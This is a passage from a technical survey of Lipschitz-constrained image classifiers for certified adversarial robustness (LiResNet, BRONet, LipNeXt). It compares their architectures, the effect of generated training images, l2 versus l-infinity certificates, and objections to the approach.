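An implementation fault made their original accuracy figures wrong, and they corrected it in October 2023. For their largest network on CIFAR-10, earlier papers quote a certified accuracy of 51.3% at radius 108/255, while Lai and colleagues later list 47.1%.

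### LiResNet

Hu, Zou and colleagues chose a simpler block for their network, LiResNet. The residual branch is a single convolution, and the activation comes after the addition. The block $x + \text{Conv}(x)$ is therefore also a single convolution, whose kernel is the branch's kernel with 1 added at the entry that copies each channel to itself. One can compute its Lipschitz constant directly, which accounts for all cancellation between the two paths.

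LiResNet's loss raises each wrong class's score by the most it could gain on the correct class's score when the input is perturbed, given the network's current Lipschitz constants. Training therefore balances small constants against large margins instead of forcing the Lipschitz constant to be 1.

The skip connection helps training even though the block equals a convolution, because the block starts close to an exact copy of its input and passes gradients back more easily. Hu and colleagues compared three kinds of block on CIFAR-10, each with 256 channels and the same loss. The table gives certified accuracy at 36/255.

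| Blocks | Plain convolution | Ordinary residual block | LiResNet block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64.0% | 60.3% | 65.5% |
| 12 | 59.2% | 60.0% | 66.3% |
| 18 | Did not converge | 60.1% | 66.6% |

This is unusually direct evidence that a skip connection can help certified training. The networks in the plain and LiResNet columns can represent the same functions, yet the gap between them grows from 1.5 points at 6 blocks to 7.1 points at 12. The LiResNet block also has learned channel multipliers and a factor that weakens the branch, so the skip connection may not account for the whole gap. Deep networks with ordinary residual blocks remained trainable but certified fewer images than a plain network with six convolutions. LiResNet's accuracy also stopped improving with depth, levelling off at 66.9% with 30 blocks.

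The choice of layer matters less once the rest of the network and its training improve. When Hu and colleagues replaced LiResNet's blocks with SDP-based layers, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 66.9% to 59.5%. In a later comparison by Lai and colleagues, which used extra dense layers, a new loss and generated training images, the gap was 1.3 points (78.1% against 76.8%).

### Pooling and normalisation

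Few of these networks use pooling or batch normalisation. Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, explain that such modules either loosen the Lipschitz limit or have no limit.

Average pooling with non-overlapping windows shrinks distances. Over a 2 × 2 window, its Lipschitz constant is 1/2, which is reached only when all four values change by the same amount. Multiplying the output by 2 raises the constant to 1, but differences within the window are still lost.

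Max pooling over separate windows has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but overlapping windows can increase distances. If 3 × 3 windows move two positions at a time, one value can be the maximum of four windows, so increasing it by 1 increases four outputs by 1, a Euclidean distance of 2. Max pooling also discards all but the largest value in each window.

LiResNet shrinks its feature maps with strided convolutions. On ImageNet, BRONet (Lai et al.) uses l2-norm pooling, which outputs the Euclidean length of each window, so a window containing 3 and 4 becomes 5. This pooling has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and preserves the total length of the signal, but it discards the signs and positions of the values within each window. Replacing a learned strided layer with this pooling raised clean accuracy from 47.8% to 48.8% and certified accuracy from 36.6% to 37.1%.

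The Lipschitz constant of batch normalisation with fixed statistics is the largest $|\gamma|/\sigma$ of any channel. Scaling all channels by the same factor would not change the certified radius, because the margin would grow as much as the constant, but differences between channels can reduce it. If γ is 1 and two channels have standard deviations of 0.1 and 1, the constant is 10. An image whose margin depends only on the second channel then has a tenth of the certified radius it would have without the first.

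LiResNet replaces batch normalisation with two simple devices in each of its $n$ blocks:

$$x + \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\,\beta\,\text{Conv}(x),$$

where β contains one learned multiplier per channel. The whole expression is linear, so the multipliers enter the computed constant exactly. BRONet applies a similar scaling to its parameters before it makes the layer orthogonal.

Layer normalisation is no substitute because it divides by a standard deviation that can be close to zero, which can make the Lipschitz constant very large. Hu, Zou and colleagues also tried transformers with Lipschitz replacements for attention. The best of these reached 63.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255, lower than LiResNet.

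### Certified accuracy up to ImageNet

LiResNet gave the first deterministic certificates on full-resolution ImageNet, and certifying all 50,000 validation images took less than a minute. Three later networks extended this work. The *Recipe* paper added eight large orthogonal dense layers, called CHORD layers, near the end of LiResNet. BRONet uses the orthogonal matrix

$$I - 2V(V^T V)^{-1}V^T,$$

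which reverses the signal in the directions spanned by the columns of $V$ and leaves the rest unchanged. Giving $V$ fewer columns than rows makes the matrix cheap to compute and prevents it from reversing everything.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) update orthogonal matrices directly, in steps that keep them orthogonal, instead of rebuilding them from other parameters. They also replace convolutions with shifts that move some channels by one position. These shifts preserve distances exactly if values leaving one edge re-enter at the other. These changes made it practical to train networks with up to two billion parameters.

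The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy at l2 radius 36/255. M stands for million parameters, and "generated" means that training also used images from a diffusion model.

| Network | Parameters | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 49M; ImageNet 86M | 81.3%, 66.9% | 55.2%, 38.3% | 44.6%, 30.6% | 45.6%, 35.0% |
| BRONet | 68M; Tiny ImageNet 75M; ImageNet 86M | 81.6%, 70.6% | 54.3%, 40.2% | 41.2%, 29.0% | 49.3%, 37.6% |
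| LipNeXt | 256M; ImageNet 2,000M | 85.0%, 73.2% | 57.4%, 44.1% | 45.5%, 35.0% | 57.0%, 41.2% |
| CHORD LiResNet, generated | 83M | 87.0%, 78.1% | 62.1%, 50.1% | 48.4%, 37.0% | 49.0%, 38.3% |
| BRONet, generated | 68M; ImageNet 86M | 87.2%, 78.3% | 61.6%, 49.1% | – | 52.3%, 40.7% |
| LipNeXt, generated | 512M | 92.7%, 81.7% | 63.6%, 55.2% | – | – |

Generated images account for much of the progress on CIFAR-10. In the *Recipe* paper, adding them raised the same network's result from 69.2% to 78.1%. The diffusion model used only the training set, but the classifier that filtered out badly labelled images had been pretrained on 940 million other images, so the results indirectly depend on some outside data.

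On ImageNet, the largest LipNeXt beats the BRONet trained with generated images by only 0.5 points, with about 23 times as many parameters. Without generated images, the lead is 3.6 points. On Tiny ImageNet, BRONet does worse than the original LiResNet. Lai and colleagues still report a gain there because their own run of the CHORD version certified only 26.2%. They trained for a radius of 108/255, while the original LiResNet training stopped at 72/255, and the larger radius may have lowered accuracy at 36/255.

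LipNeXt's blocks have no skip connections, so even large networks can work without them. Orthogonal layers preserve the length of gradients, which removes one of the main reasons for using skip connections. In tests of one-billion-parameter networks on 400 ImageNet classes, 32 layers did best, and networks with 8 or 128 layers scored 1 to 1.5 points lower.

### Comparing l2 and l-infinity results

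These accuracies are not comparable with the l-infinity results for CNN-7, because the two certificates cover different perturbations. An l2 radius of 36/255 allows a change of 36 steps in a single pixel value, but only 0.65 of a step in each value if all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image change equally.

One can convert a certificate between the l2 and l-infinity norms, but only with a loss. The l-infinity box of radius 2/255 fits inside an l2 ball of radius 111/255. At an l2 radius of 108/255, the largest LipNeXt certifies 55.8% of CIFAR-10 images, which implies at least 55.8% at an l-infinity radius of 1.95/255. The best IBP-based networks reach about 65% at an l-infinity radius of 2/255, without generated images. In the other direction, an l-infinity certificate of 8/255 guarantees an l2 radius of only 8/255.

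Training for l2 is clearly insufficient at the larger l-infinity radius of 8/255. Under attack at that radius, BRONet classified 21.0% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, whereas networks trained with IBP are certified on about 35%. Networks can also have a limited Lipschitz constant in the l-infinity norm. *SortNet* is one example, and *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) covers another family, whose neurons compute l-infinity distances.

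### Objections and replies

The standard radius, 36/255, is very small for large images. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, it changes each value by less than a tenth of one of the 255 intensity steps. At radius 1, about seven times as large, LipNeXt's two-billion-parameter network has 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy on ImageNet. LiResNet had 18.8% and 14.2%, but with only 51 million parameters. On CIFAR-10, randomised smoothing had certified accuracy 5 to 13 percentage points higher than CHORD LiResNet at radii from 0.25 to 1.

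Using a global constant also means assuming that the network is as sensitive around every image as it is at its most sensitive point. For a 37-million-parameter BRONet on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 69.9% at a radius of 36/255, compared with 76.1% accuracy under attack. At 108/255, certified accuracy was 40.4% and accuracy under attack was 62.6%. Some of that 22-point gap may be due to attacks that failed to find a harmful perturbation, but much of it could be robustness that the global constant is too loose to certify.

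The certificate is valid only if the computed Lipschitz constant is no lower than the true one. Lai and colleagues found that one earlier orthogonal layer was still measurably non-orthogonal after 50 iterations of the algorithm that constructs it. LiResNet estimates its constants by power iteration, which approaches the true value from below, so stopping too early would overstate the certified radius.

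The most persistent objection to Lipschitz networks is that they cannot fit the data well enough. In principle, the constraint limits only margins and leaves the possible decision boundaries unchanged, because dividing any Lipschitz network's scores by its constant gives a 1-Lipschitz function with the same predictions. In practice, the first LiResNets could not even overfit CIFAR-10. Lai and colleagues give a theorem in which a lower bound on the training loss for margins rises as the Lipschitz constant falls. The bound is uninformative for CIFAR-10 because it subtracts a term proportional to the norm of the images, and for typical images that term is far larger than the highest possible loss. Their measurements are more persuasive, because no training image reached a margin of 2 even under a loss that rewards large margins.

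Hu and colleagues respond by scaling up the network. On the 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1, widening LipNeXt fourfold raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, with no sign of levelling off. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, quadrupling the parameters from 64 to 256 million raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. They attribute this kind of decline to overfitting on a small dataset, whereas LiResNet's problem was underfitting.
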